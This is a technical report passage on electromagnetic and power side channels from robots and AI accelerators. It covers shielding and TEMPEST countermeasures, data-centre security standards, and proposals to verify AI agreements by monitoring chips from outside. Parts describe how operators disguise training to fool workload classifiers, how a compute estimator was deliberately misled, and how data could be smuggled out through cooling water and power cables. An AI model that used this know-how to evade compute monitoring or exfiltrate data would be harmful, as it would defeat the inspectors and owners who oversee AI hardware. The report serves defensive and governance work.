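Someone a few metres away could plausibly learn the structure of a robot's vision network, but nobody has shown this. The structure may also have little value as a secret, because many robot builders start from published networks. An eavesdropper would then only need to identify which one the robot runs, which is easier than reconstructing an unknown design.

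### Racks of server accelerators

No published study appears to have measured the emissions of data-centre accelerators from a distance. All the distant recordings described here are of consumer cards, and there are reasons to doubt that the results apply to data-centre accelerators.

On a consumer card, the memory chips surround the processor and connect to it through several centimetres of circuit board. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 have stacks of memory in the same package as the processor, with connections only millimetres long. Shorter connections make poorer antennas, so the memory signal may well be weaker, but without measurements this is only a guess. Servers also have metal cases and usually stand in metal racks, which may weaken the signal further.

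Large models are also often split across several GPUs, so the signal from any one GPU would show only part of the network. Xiao and colleagues left this case for future work. Neither they nor Liang and colleagues tested a GPU running several jobs at once. Both groups propose running a second network to hide the first, so they evidently expect overlapping jobs to make eavesdropping harder.

The closest thing to a test with neighbouring machines is a small experiment by Zhan and colleagues. They put two computers with identical RX 580 cards less than a metre apart and recorded them from 3 metres away. One showed a blinking cursor and the other played a video. The researchers could pick up only the computer they wanted by choosing where to place the antenna. When it received both, they could still separate the signals because the two memory clocks ran at very slightly different speeds. Kuhn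 used the same effect to tell identical computers' screens apart.

This is encouraging for a listener, but the test used two desktop computers doing very different things, which is much simpler than a hall with thousands of accelerators. With more cards, it is more likely that some of their clocks will run at nearly the same frequency. GPUs training one model together also work in step, which would make it harder to isolate a single card but might make the rhythm of the whole job easier to detect.

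The nearest published measurement on data-centre hardware is by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power supply wires of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a trained model, and work unrelated to AI. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the GPU updated the model's weights.

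These results show that the H200's current carries information about its work, but not that the information can be picked up from a distance. Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kilohertz. At those frequencies, the near field extends for more than 2 kilometres, so the magnetic field from the wires would weaken rapidly with distance, even within the room. The GPU was also running one job at a time, in a loop.

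A listener might do better measuring the building's wiring than picking up signals through the air. Sen Gupta (2023) measured the voltage at a single point in a data centre's power network and used the interference from the servers' power supplies to estimate how much power each server was drawing. For ten commercial servers from Dell and Lenovo, the average error was below about 7 percent. These were ordinary servers, not racks of accelerators, and the method did not identify what they were computing.

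## Shielding and other countermeasures

Researchers have recovered the structure of a neural network from a graphics card 6 metres away, but their method failed at 7 metres. A countermeasure shortens this distance until a listener would have to stand somewhere the owner controls. The U.S. Air Force manual *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) gives the aim as containing compromising emanations within an "inspectable space", roughly the area around the equipment that the owner can search and guard.

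### Distance, shielding, filtering and masking

The memorandum that Senator Ron Wyden's office published in March 2026 names four approaches the US government has taken: distance, shielding, filtering and masking. The first three weaken the signal that reaches the listener. Masking adds noise without weakening the signal.

Keeping eavesdroppers farther away requires land but no equipment. It works best against low-frequency emanations, because a motor drive's near field fades much faster with distance than the far field of a GPU's clock.

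Metal shielding works best against high frequencies. A field that meets a metal sheet drives currents in it, which oppose the field and turn its energy into heat, so the field fades with depth. The skin depth, δ = √(2/(ωμσ)), describes this fading, where ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its conductivity. *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design* (Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss in a sheet of thickness t as about 8.69 × t/δ decibels.

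Copper's skin depth is 6.6 micrometres at 100 megahertz, so a copper sheet 1 millimetre thick should absorb about 1,300 dB, more than anyone could measure. At 20 kilohertz, where some motor electronics switch, the skin depth is nearly half a millimetre and the same sheet absorbs only about 19 dB. Against low-frequency magnetic fields, Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues recommend magnetic materials and more distance rather than thin foil.

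Real enclosures achieve far less than 1,300 dB because signals leak through doors, seams, vents and cable entries. The best published figure is about 100 dB of attenuation between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. MIRI reports this figure from tests of some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures. The U.S. Air Force required only 50 dB for shielded rooms and buildings, plus an extra 10 dB initially to allow for wear.

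In the far field, even 50 dB of shielding cuts a listener's range by a factor of about 316. Xiao and colleagues could still recover a network's structure at 6 metres, a distance that this shielding would reduce to about 2 centimetres. A listener with equipment 30 dB better could reach about 190 metres without the shield and 60 centimetres with it. These distances are calculated, not measured, since nobody has published a test of their method against a shielded room.

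Filtering reduces the signals that leave along wires. A power filter passes the mains current at 50 or 60 hertz and blocks frequencies above a cut-off. MIRI notes that the cut-off has to be at least ten times the mains frequency or the filter wastes too much power, and that commercial TEMPEST filters typically leave a band open in the kilohertz range. The filter also has to be at the wall of the enclosure, because any cable between the wall and a filter deeper inside can still radiate.

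Masking hides the signal among other signals. If a machine repeats its operations, a listener can average over the repetitions, so random noise slows the listener but may not stop them. Noise from similar machines nearby protects even less if each machine runs at a slightly different frequency, as van Eck's terminals and Zhan and colleagues' two graphics cards did.

The memorandum also mentions encryption, which lets the signal out but makes the data in it unreadable. This suits cables and storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it. Homomorphic encryption avoids that step but takes much more computing. Encryption also hides only the values. Xiao and colleagues worked out a network's layers from the amount and timing of its memory traffic, so encrypting that traffic would probably not have stopped them.

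### Red and black

A shielded machine can still leak signals through nearby equipment and metalwork. Red/black separation therefore keeps equipment and wiring that handle readable secrets (red) apart from those that handle only encrypted or harmless information (black). A U.S. Air Force manual explains that the wires, circuit tracks and metal covers of black equipment act as receiving antennas. A telephone beside a red computer can pick up the computer's signal, which the telephone line then carries out of the building. Water pipes, air ducts and structural steel can do the same, so the manual recommends a non-conducting break where they leave the controlled area.

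The manual allows a shorter distance between machines if other measures are taken. If it requires a metre between a red and a black machine, isolating the black machine's signal lines reduces this to 15 centimetres, and shielding the red machine reduces it to 5. Turning the machines so that their internal wiring is no longer parallel halves the required distance, because parallel wires pick up the most from each other. The distance rule normally does not apply if the black lines are optical fibre or run more than a kilometre before leaving the controlled area, provided that the power lines are also under control.

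The manual specifies 100 dB of isolation at audio frequencies, 80 dB for video and 60 dB for digital signals where red and black circuits meet at a switch. It also warns that people forget the separation distances when offices are rearranged.

### NATO's three levels

Armies and ministries usually buy equipment that a laboratory has already tested. NATO's standard for this, SDIP-27, has three levels, which public descriptions tie to how close a listener could get:

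| Level | Assumed position of the listener |
|---|---|
| A | Almost alongside, for example in the next room |
| B | No closer than about 20 metres |
| C | No closer than about 100 metres |

Level A is the strictest. If the far-field rule held at all these distances, equipment that is safe at 100 metres would have to emit 14 dB less to be safe at 20 metres, and another 26 dB less to be safe at 1 metre. The limits are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they follow this pattern. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues describe the levels without giving limit values.

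A building's attenuation can compensate for equipment that is less protected against emanations. The U.S. Air Force measured how much a building attenuates signals and how strongly each machine emits, then matched the two. By the same reasoning, walls that attenuate signals by 14 dB would allow a level C machine to be used where a listener could come within 20 metres.

According to the Air Force manual, certified equipment costs two to five times as much as ordinary equipment. That is closer to what industry sources told Congress's auditors in 1986 than to the Air Force's own estimate at the time.

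### Why interference rules are not enough

Nearly every electronic product on sale has passed an emissions test, but the test's limits exist to protect radio services and other equipment from interference. They cap how much a device emits, regardless of whether the emissions carry meaningful information.

An interference test could give nearly the same reading for two monitors that emit tones of the same strength and frequency, even if one tone is steady and the other rises and falls slightly with the brightness of each pixel. Only the varying tone would reveal the picture. In practice, van Eck could read terminals that met the limits proposed at the time.

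Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues describe how a TEMPEST test differs from an ordinary one. The testers may cover a wider range of frequencies, they look for signals that change in step with the data, and they set up the antenna and cables to match the listener they are worried about. In one example, a peak barely visible in an ordinary scan turns out to follow the keystrokes on a keyboard once the tester lines the two up in time.

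Some methods of passing the interference test do little for secrecy. Varying a clock's frequency, for example, lowers the peak that the test records by spreading the same energy over a wider band. This did make Kuhn's television sets harder to eavesdrop on, but the test does not check for that. Conversely, a badly worn motor may fail the test and reveal only that it is running.

### What researchers have tried

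The experiments on screens, cameras and chips include a few comparisons that show what a countermeasure does. Most of the researchers were studying the leak and changed one thing to see its effect.

| Change | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metal case instead of plastic (van Eck) | Computer terminals | Range fell from about 50 to 10 metres |
| Ferrite ring on an internal cable (Kuhn) | One television set | Signal barely recognisable beyond 1 to 2 metres |
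| 3-centimetre cable instead of 15 (Long and colleagues) | Camera | Range fell from 2.7 metres to 50 centimetres |
| Memory speed fixed (Zhan and colleagues) | RTX 3060 graphics card | Websites became easier to identify |
| Eight or more units running at once (Brosch and colleagues) | Multiplying units on an FPGA | 100,000 recordings recovered no weights |

After the result with the memory speed, the owner of a GPU cannot assume that silencing the known signal makes the card quieter overall.

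*ShieldBypass* (Awal and Rahman, 2026) is the only recent paper in this report that tests shields placed over a chip. Awal and Rahman covered a simple processor, built on an FPGA, with each of three shielding materials in turn and held a probe just outside while the processor sat idle, blinked a light or did heavy arithmetic. Such states are easy to tell apart by their emissions when the chip is unshielded, but with any of the three materials in place, the passive measurements lost most of their power to distinguish the programs.

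Awal and Rahman then sent a radio signal at the shielded chip and measured the reflection. The chip's activity slightly changes how it reflects the signal, and they could still tell the three programs apart. Each shield works mainly within a certain band of frequencies, and they chose frequencies outside it. This method is active rather than passive and needs a probe close to the shield, so it matters more for captured equipment than for equipment behind a fence. The test was also easy, because the three programs were very different from one another.

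Other measures remain suggestions, such as running a second network on the same GPU to hide the first. A listener might learn to recognise the combination if the decoy were always the same network. Singh and colleagues propose charging a chip's circuits more slowly, a change the chip's designer would have to make.

There appears to be no published comparison of the same robot arm with and without a countermeasure. The experiments suggest that banning phones near the machines would be an inexpensive measure, because the sound and magnetic attacks on 3D printers relied on phones. Hojjati and colleagues recommend this in their title, "Leave Your Phone at the Door". A ban would not stop the attacker Shah and colleagues had in mind, a technician who hides an antenna beside the robot.

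### A fixed controller cabinet

PLCs are easier to protect than robots or AI chips. They usually sit in fixed steel cabinets, and factories can often keep strangers tens of metres away. The published experiments on PLCs needed a probe on the chip or an antenna within about 30 centimetres. An ordinary closed cabinet and a fence may therefore be enough against an outsider, though nobody seems to have measured how far away a controller's emanations can be picked up when its cabinet is closed.

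The cables that leave the cabinet are a greater weakness. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues call cables the most common route for leaks, because they make good antennas. A shielded motor cable helps only if its shield connects to the cabinet wall around the cable's full circumference. If a short length of twisted wire joins the two instead, the wire impedes high-frequency current, which then flows along the outside of the cable and makes it radiate. A poor connector also cancels the benefit of a good cable.

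Emissions from the drives are harder to suppress than those from the controller. Much of the drives' emission is at low frequencies, where thin steel absorbs less and a power filter may let the signal through. Distance makes up for much of this in the air, because the near field weakens so quickly, but not along the mains. A factory that shares a transformer with its neighbours would therefore need to address emissions through its power supply before shielding its walls.

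Red/black separation also suits factories, at least in principle. The wiring between controller, drives and sensors is red if the process is secret, and the office telephone, fire alarm and remote maintenance lines are black. In many plants, red and black lines probably share cable trays because nobody considered eavesdropping when laying them out. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, tells government agencies to assess the threat as early as possible in a project, because changes always cost more after the design is finished.

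### A moving robot

All four approaches are harder to apply to a machine that moves. A shielded room can protect a robot that stays inside it, but not one that drives between buildings or works among the public. The memorandum makes the same point about any device that leaves a protected space. Distance also offers little protection if a listener can walk up to the robot.

The remaining option is to shield the robot itself. Weight is less of an obstacle for the computing module and the cameras, which emit at high frequencies, than for the motors. Aluminium foil 0.05 millimetres thick weighs about 135 grams per square metre and would in theory absorb about 160 dB at 1 gigahertz. Steel 1 millimetre thick would block more of the motors' emissions, but it weighs nearly 8 kilograms per square metre. A robot with 1.5 square metres of surface would carry about 12 kilograms of it, a serious load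 for a battery-powered machine.

The joints are a bigger problem because each one is a gap in the metal, and cables have to pass through it and bend with each movement. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues warn that where equipment vibrates or corrodes, the choice of metals and surface finishes becomes part of the security design, because a shield works only while its parts stay in firm contact. A robot arm vibrates and flexes as it works, so a shield that passed its test when new could get worse over months without anyone noticing. The Air Force's 10 dB allowance for wear was for rooms, not robot arms.

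Movement also undermines the Air Force's allowance for turning machines so that their wiring is not parallel, because an arm that swings past a fixed cable will be parallel to it at some point in most cycles.

Shielding also makes cooling harder, because a sealed metal box traps heat from the module that runs the robot's networks. The Signal Corps rejected Bell's shielded mixer in the 1940s partly for this reason. Modern designers can use a honeycomb vent, a panel of narrow metal tubes that lets air through, while radio waves much longer than the tubes are wide die out inside them. The vent slows the air and takes up space, which is scarce in small robots. A robot could instead pass heat directly through its metal shell, as many sealed industrial computers do.

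Mobile robots also usually communicate by radio. Their antenna has to be outside the shield, and the wire to it can carry other signals out, so it needs a filter that passes only the wanted radio signal. Masking suits these robots poorly too, because a noise transmitter would drain the battery and might disturb the robot's own link. Many countries also forbid jamming.

A designer can still do a good deal at little cost. Long and colleagues' cable test suggests that mounting the camera processor right behind the lens would cut the eavesdropping range severalfold. Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues recommend reducing emissions at the source, with slower signal edges and small current loops, before adding metal shielding. The camera could also encrypt the picture before sending it down the cable, if the robot's builder is willing to pay for a camera with its own encryption chip. None of these groups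 tested these measures on a robot.

### A data centre

A data centre is stationary and may have a large site around it, so distance alone can provide much of the protection. At a fence 200 metres away, a card's signal would be about 30 dB weaker than at the maximum range of Xiao and colleagues' method. Inside the fence, a hall of accelerators is difficult to shield because its enormous flows of air or water, electricity and data each need an opening in the shielding.

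For this reason, MIRI doubts that an enclosure around AI racks could easily reach the 100 dB of a 94-106 enclosure. It proposes a cheaper steel box around a group of eight racks instead. Air, water and cables would enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and mesh would cover the vents. Transmitters inside the box would fill it with noise, and sensors would monitor for signals that should not be there. MIRI has not built a prototype.

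Cooling water needs its own countermeasures because it conducts electricity. Someone smuggling data out could put a small varying voltage on the water and read it further down the pipe, at a rate MIRI estimates could be hundreds of kilobits per second. The proposal is to earth the pipes and break the column of water by letting it fall through open air in a tank inside the enclosure. Accidental data leaks through the water are much less likely to matter.

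Power cables are probably the weakest point. MIRI calculates that if a signal in a 10-kilohertz open band were as strong as the noise, each cable could carry up to 10,000 bits per second. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, so together they could carry up to 640,000 bits per second. Both figures are upper limits for a deliberate sender, and MIRI expects added noise to reduce the limit to tens of bits per second per cable.

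The frequencies that a filter lets through matter for accidental leaks too. When Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work on an H200, most of the useful signal was below about 20 kilohertz, so a filter that passes part of that range may also pass some of the useful signal. But they measured the wires of one GPU, while a building's supply carries the combined load of thousands, smoothed by each server's power supply. Nobody has published a test on the far side of a TEMPEST filter.

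The masking by many machines predicted in the memorandum may work for servers doing unrelated jobs. It may fail on the power feed during a large training run, because GPUs working in step pause at the same moments and their changes in power draw add up.

MIRI estimates that the parts for its whole design would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, this is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the hardware cost. The estimate came from a three-week survey and uses mass-production prices, although manufacturers now mostly make power filters by hand to order. Filters and noise electronics account for most of the total, while the steel for one enclosure costs only a few hundred dollars. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart or destroying ten racks to check them for hidden devices would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

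### Guidance for AI data centres

The most demanding public guidance comes from a project to protect AI companies from the strongest intelligence agencies. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, defined five levels of security for AI model weights, and the fifth is meant to protect against such attackers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force of AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists is working out how to reach that level.

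*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It requires all equipment that can reach protected information to be in a "Red Zone", a room built to US rules for intelligence facilities. The room has radio shielding and dedicated power-conditioning equipment, and wireless devices are forbidden. The machines that hold model weights must also be in shielded racks built to NSA 94-106.

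Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions which TEMPEST zone the rooms should meet, whether the racks need the full 94-106 attenuation or less, and how to isolate power and cooling that several Red Zones share. They also ask whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify such a room. They cite TEMPEST/1-92 for the room's countermeasures, but its title refers to laboratory test requirements, and the Air Force used it as a standard for equipment, with a separate figure for rooms.

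MIRI and the task force seem to disagree about whether protection can wait. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to plan and say these cannot be added at short notice, while MIRI thinks most of its design could go into an existing data centre quickly. The difference comes largely from their aims. MIRI would tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow for copying a large model. The task force also wants to protect encryption keys, and a leak at that rate would reveal a 256-bit key in a fraction of a second.

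The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed widely used security standards and found that they rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. It advises operators to start from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and add to it, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft a month later. The catalogue's control on emissions directs organisations to follow national policy according to the classification of their information, but a private company's model weights normally have no classification.

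NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a related project. It mentions side channels mainly as a danger between customers who share the same machines. The public comment period on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

### When the owner is the listener

Countermeasures that block an eavesdropper also block the owner's external monitor. In Khan and colleagues' test with added noise, a loss of 5 dB made their monitor unreliable, and a modest shield causes a larger loss.

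The owner can put the sensor inside the shield, as MIRI proposes. But the sensor then records the signal the shield is meant to contain, so its cable is red and needs the same care as any other red line. An optical fibre avoids the electrical leak. Sending out only an alarm, instead of the whole recording, reduces what an attacker could steal.

Noise is easier to reconcile with monitoring, provided the owner generates it. Someone who knows the exact noise signal can subtract it, and MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radios removed 39 dB of their own noise this way. An outsider who doesn't know the signal has to average repeated measurements instead.

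Chips that emit less make monitoring harder for the owner than shielding does, because even a sensor inside the shield can't detect emissions that the chip doesn't produce. A robot's owner could still monitor it by sound, since its motors and gears make noise even if the designer reduces radio emissions. The acoustic check that Erdogan and colleagues tested should therefore work on a shielded arm, unless its covers also muffle the noise.

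## Proposals to monitor AI hardware through its emissions

An owner that monitors its own machines knows what they are supposed to be doing, but a government that wants to check another country's AI projects has only that country's declarations. Several researchers have proposed testing these declarations with sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals from outside the chips, so that the inspector does not have to trust the chips or the people who run them.

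### One layer out of six

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Under it, rivals such as the United States and China might agree, for example, to test powerful models for certain dangers before releasing them widely. Each country would declare what its large computing clusters were doing, and an inspector would check. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

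The researchers describe six largely independent ways to check: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, analog sensors outside the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. The analog sensors would record power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. The researchers discuss power by far the most, and mention magnetic measurements mainly as a possible help in interpreting the power data.

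The sensors would support only the claim that a country's declared work accounts for nearly all the computing its chips did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. It cannot show that the declarations are honest. To check that, the inspector would rerun random pieces of the declared training on separate, trusted chips and compare the results.

### Accounting for the chips' time

In the simplest form of compute accounting, an inspector compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have needed. The inspector calculates the hours needed by dividing the declared operations by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak the software reaches.

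Suppose a company declares a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the inspector assumes 50 percent utilisation. Each chip then does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run should take a million chip-hours. If the sensors show 1.25 million, 250,000 chip-hours are unexplained. But an honest company whose software reached only 40 percent of the peak would produce the same reading.

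According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The inspector has to assume high utilisation, because assuming low utilisation would leave room for undeclared work. To be fair to honest operators, they suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and offering companies technical help to reach it.

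The inspector could instead start from energy, multiplying the measured energy by the number of operations the chip does per joule. That number changes with the chip's clock speed, its temperature and the type of arithmetic. The time of day can matter too, since Meta noticed that its training speed for the Llama 3 models varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day. Training software also repeats some calculations to avoid fetching stored results, so the chip uses energy on more operations than the training needs.

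The third method compares the detailed pattern of a chip's power or other signals with the pattern the declared work should produce. It most closely resembles the experiments on graphics cards, and amounts to profiling with the operator's consent. The inspector would need to run the declared work on a similar chip. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to make different work produce the same pattern.

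*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cruder check for undeclared chips, called "power accounting", which compares a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from the declared chips. A few ordinary electricity meters could measure the actual draw. But Baker and colleagues point out that a meter covering a whole building also measures cooling and other equipment, whose power use the inspector has to estimate and subtract.

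### How ready the sensors are, and who sees the readings

Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors could not rely on the sensors, or on any other technical layer inside or outside the chips, until researchers have made substantial progress. For the sensors, researchers still have to predict the power pattern of a given job, design or choose suitable devices, build tamper-proof enclosures, and find ways to detect faked training records. As of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of these problems.

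The researchers think sensors suit agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm, because sensors infer a chip's work from the outside. Keeping the margin of error small might require one sensor per chip, and therefore millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The operator would worry that the inspector's sensors were also collecting secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design for the sensors, and that the operator scan them, take a random sample apart and limit what data can leave the site. Inspectors could read the logs on site with an escort, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants.

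Confidential analysis would run on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspector would secure the computers, and the operator would control the room around them. The researchers note that this room might need shielding, because the inspector's computers could leak the operator's data through electromagnetic emissions.

### Magnetic fields and hidden mining

The experiments that used emissions to detect misuse of GPUs focused on cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who controls the computer can switch off security software, but not a separate sensor outside the case. Earlier researchers had used magnetic signals to detect mining on ordinary processors. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) did the same for GPUs with a magnetic sensor costing about $3.

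Mining alternates short calculations with many memory reads, and the GPU distributes this work to its cores in regular batches. The current in the power cable rises and falls with the batches, which gives the magnetic field a sharp peak at one frequency, about 1,500 hertz on a GTX 1080 Ti. When the researchers removed either the calculations or the memory reads from the mining program, the peak disappeared. Training a neural network, rendering graphics, decoding video and simulating physics did not produce it.

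They tested 14 GPU models from Nvidia and AMD, with 80 legitimate tasks for comparison, 36 of which kept the GPU more than 99 percent busy. The first row of the table is an average over all 14 models. The other rows come from tests on a GTX 1080 Ti, except for the row on unfamiliar models.

| Condition | Mining detected |
|---|---|
| GPU models included in the training data | 98.6 percent |
| Room with more than 30 servers | 97.4 percent |
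| 28 centimetres from a plastic side panel | At least 98.3 percent |
| 24 centimetres from a metal side panel | At least 91.5 percent |
| Trained on one model, tested on 13 others | 83.3 percent |
| Demanding graphics program running at the same time | Below 50 percent |

The metal panel reduced the range by only about 4 centimetres, as expected at such low frequencies. The RTX 3070 did worst among the unfamiliar models, at 49 percent, because its magnetic signal was noisier.

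The false alarm rate per check averaged 0.31 percent and was at most 0.69 percent on any model. But at the average rate, a monitor that checks once a second would raise about 270 false alarms a day for each GPU, a problem that PLC monitoring also has.

Jay Abbott, a British security consultant quoted in a Communications of the ACM article on the work, compared the method to TEMPEST and wanted to see its false-positive rate on work that resembles mining, such as rendering or cracking passwords. The researchers had included rendering among their legitimate tasks.

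In *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that a detector trained on examples of cryptocurrency mining will miss new kinds. They trained theirs only on the magnetic signals of legitimate programs, so it flags anything that doesn't match them. They reported average accuracy gains of 25.5 and 17.8 percent, apparently for Nvidia and AMD cards respectively. This approach avoids that problem, but the detector may flag every new legitimate program until someone adds it to the training data.

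Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect than undeclared AI work because it repeats a fixed pattern that legitimate programs seldom share. An inspector looking for forbidden training would have to distinguish it from permitted training.

### Power at the wires

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, which distinguished training from other work on an H200, is the best test so far of analog sensors on a data-centre chip. They measured power, but their clamp probably measured current by sensing the magnetic field around the wires, so there is little difference between measuring power and measuring emissions at a few millimetres.

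*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a chip's current fits the work its operator has declared, which is the question an inspector would ask. It also uses an H200 and external current sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concerns the amount of computing rather than its type. It derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing a given power recording could conceal, and considers what an inspector gains from having information beyond the recording. An upper limit is more useful to an inspector than an average error, which gives little indication of how much a determined cheat could hide.

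### Estimating the size of a training run

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, and companies themselves report how many they used. In 2026 one researcher tried to estimate this count independently, starting with a Jetson Orin Nano. The readings came from the board's built-in power sensor and a counter of memory activity, not from emissions. An operator with control of the board could in principle falsify the readings.

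The researcher ran small mock training jobs on random data and kept the 21 that used at least 80 percent of the GPU's time. The researcher then repeatedly calibrated the formula on 14 of those jobs and tested it on the other seven. The average error was 4.5 percent, but in 59 percent of the repetitions the estimate for at least one job was off by more than 10 percent.

The same approach did worse on a computer with two V100s, an older data-centre GPU. Across 88 different jobs, the median error was 15.1 percent using power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs, 12.9 percent using power alone, and 10.4 percent using a small neural network. The power-only result is encouraging for external sensors, since power is easier to measure from outside than memory traffic. But when the researcher altered jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate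 was 41 percent too low.

With an error that large, a run of almost 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations could be estimated at less than 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in effect until January 2025. The same researcher designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it, so a separate team might do better or worse at either.

### The chip's own counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a trained model) and work unrelated to AI on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent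 of other work.

If the last figure applies to each 30-second stretch of recording, a GPU that never trains anything would get about 88 false flags a day. Because a large training run lasts weeks, an inspector could wait for many flags before acting. That would filter out random errors, but not the repeated false flags from a legitimate program that the classifier always misclassifies.

When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on ordinary, undisguised work. Its accuracy often fell below 50 percent when they trained it on a single consumer card and tested it on data-centre cards. An inspector would therefore need recordings from a range of data-centre hardware, but perhaps not from every model.

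Rahman and Tajdari used an external sensor in only one check, where they tested the card's reported power figures with a smart plug on a desktop computer. Their results depend on an operator being unable to forge the counters, and they say preventing forgery would require tamper-resistant hardware that today's GPUs lack.

### The case for measuring from outside

External sensors would not depend on the chip's own reports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. They propose sending the GPU puzzles and timing the replies, which should be late if the GPU is busy with other work. They treat the delays as clues to how busy the GPU is, not as proof, and the puzzles use computing time and power.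 *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* suggests using probes to measure the GPU's electromagnetic emissions as another way to deal with forged counters.

Sensors could also be added to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features built into current AI chips would withstand attacks by a government, and replacing millions of chips would cost billions of dollars. A sensor is much simpler than a GPU, so both sides could examine it properly.

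Privacy is another argument for such monitoring, because a sensor that records only power or temperature does not capture the model's weights, its training data or its users' requests. One reading per second is much too slow to follow the layers of a typical network, but Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that it is enough to recognise most training.

### The case against

An operator who knows roughly how a monitor works can change or disguise the computation being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each against a classifier trained on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent overall. It was between 43 and 87 percent against disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's workings, and averaged 95.2 percent against the rest. All the disguises that spread training over several GPUs failed almost completely, a result that matters more for large models.

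Training and inference can also look alike when no one is trying to disguise them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text, and they expect this to remain a reliable clue. But a power sensor does not measure how much text the chip has processed, so the same energy use could come from training on some text or from inference on about three times as much. The classifier therefore also needs other features, such as how power and memory use change together.

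In all of these experiments, accuracy fell on unfamiliar hardware unless the training data already covered many similar GPUs. An inspector would therefore need to recalibrate with fresh recordings for new chips and new software, and would have to get those recordings from companies that might want the baseline to be slightly inaccurate.

Rui Xiao of the MagTracer team says GPUs' magnetic fields can be used for both attack and defence, so a sensor that protects a data centre can also be used to spy on it. Maia and colleagues used a $3 magnetic sensor to work out the structure of neural networks, and Communications of the ACM describes that sensor as identical to the one in MagTracer. The article overstates the risk when it says thieves could get everything they need to copy a model this way, because the method did not recover the weights.

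Slower sensors would reveal less but also detect less. Xiao and colleagues found that the GPU's built-in power readings, at about 100 a second, were generally too slow to detect mining. An agreement would have to set how detailed the readings may be, and no experiment has yet shown whether a single level of detail can be enough for the inspector and still safe for the operator.

Cankaya makes a more basic objection in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from MIRI. Knowing the total computing behind a model, or the split between training and inference, does little to show whether a country has kept a rule such as "release only models that have passed these tests". Cankaya would instead copy the data passing between machines, and use radio and sound sensors only to catch data leaking out. Those sensors would send the inspector only an alarm. Baker and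 colleagues partly agree, since they rank simple workload classification as a supplement to the six layers.

Cankaya also warns that a mismatch could result from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspector's software, and the two governments would need an agreed way to find out which before either accused the other. MIRI notes that shielded enclosures would also need monitoring and inspection for tampering.

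### Robots

None of these proposals covers AI-driven robots. A robot normally carries one or a few chips, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues consider, and it usually runs a network trained elsewhere. The Jetson experiment used a robot builder's module, but it measured imitation training jobs on a bench.

For robots, the nearest published work is Erdogan and colleagues' sound-based check. Shah and colleagues' idea of watching for drift is closer to monitoring by radio emissions, but it is untested.

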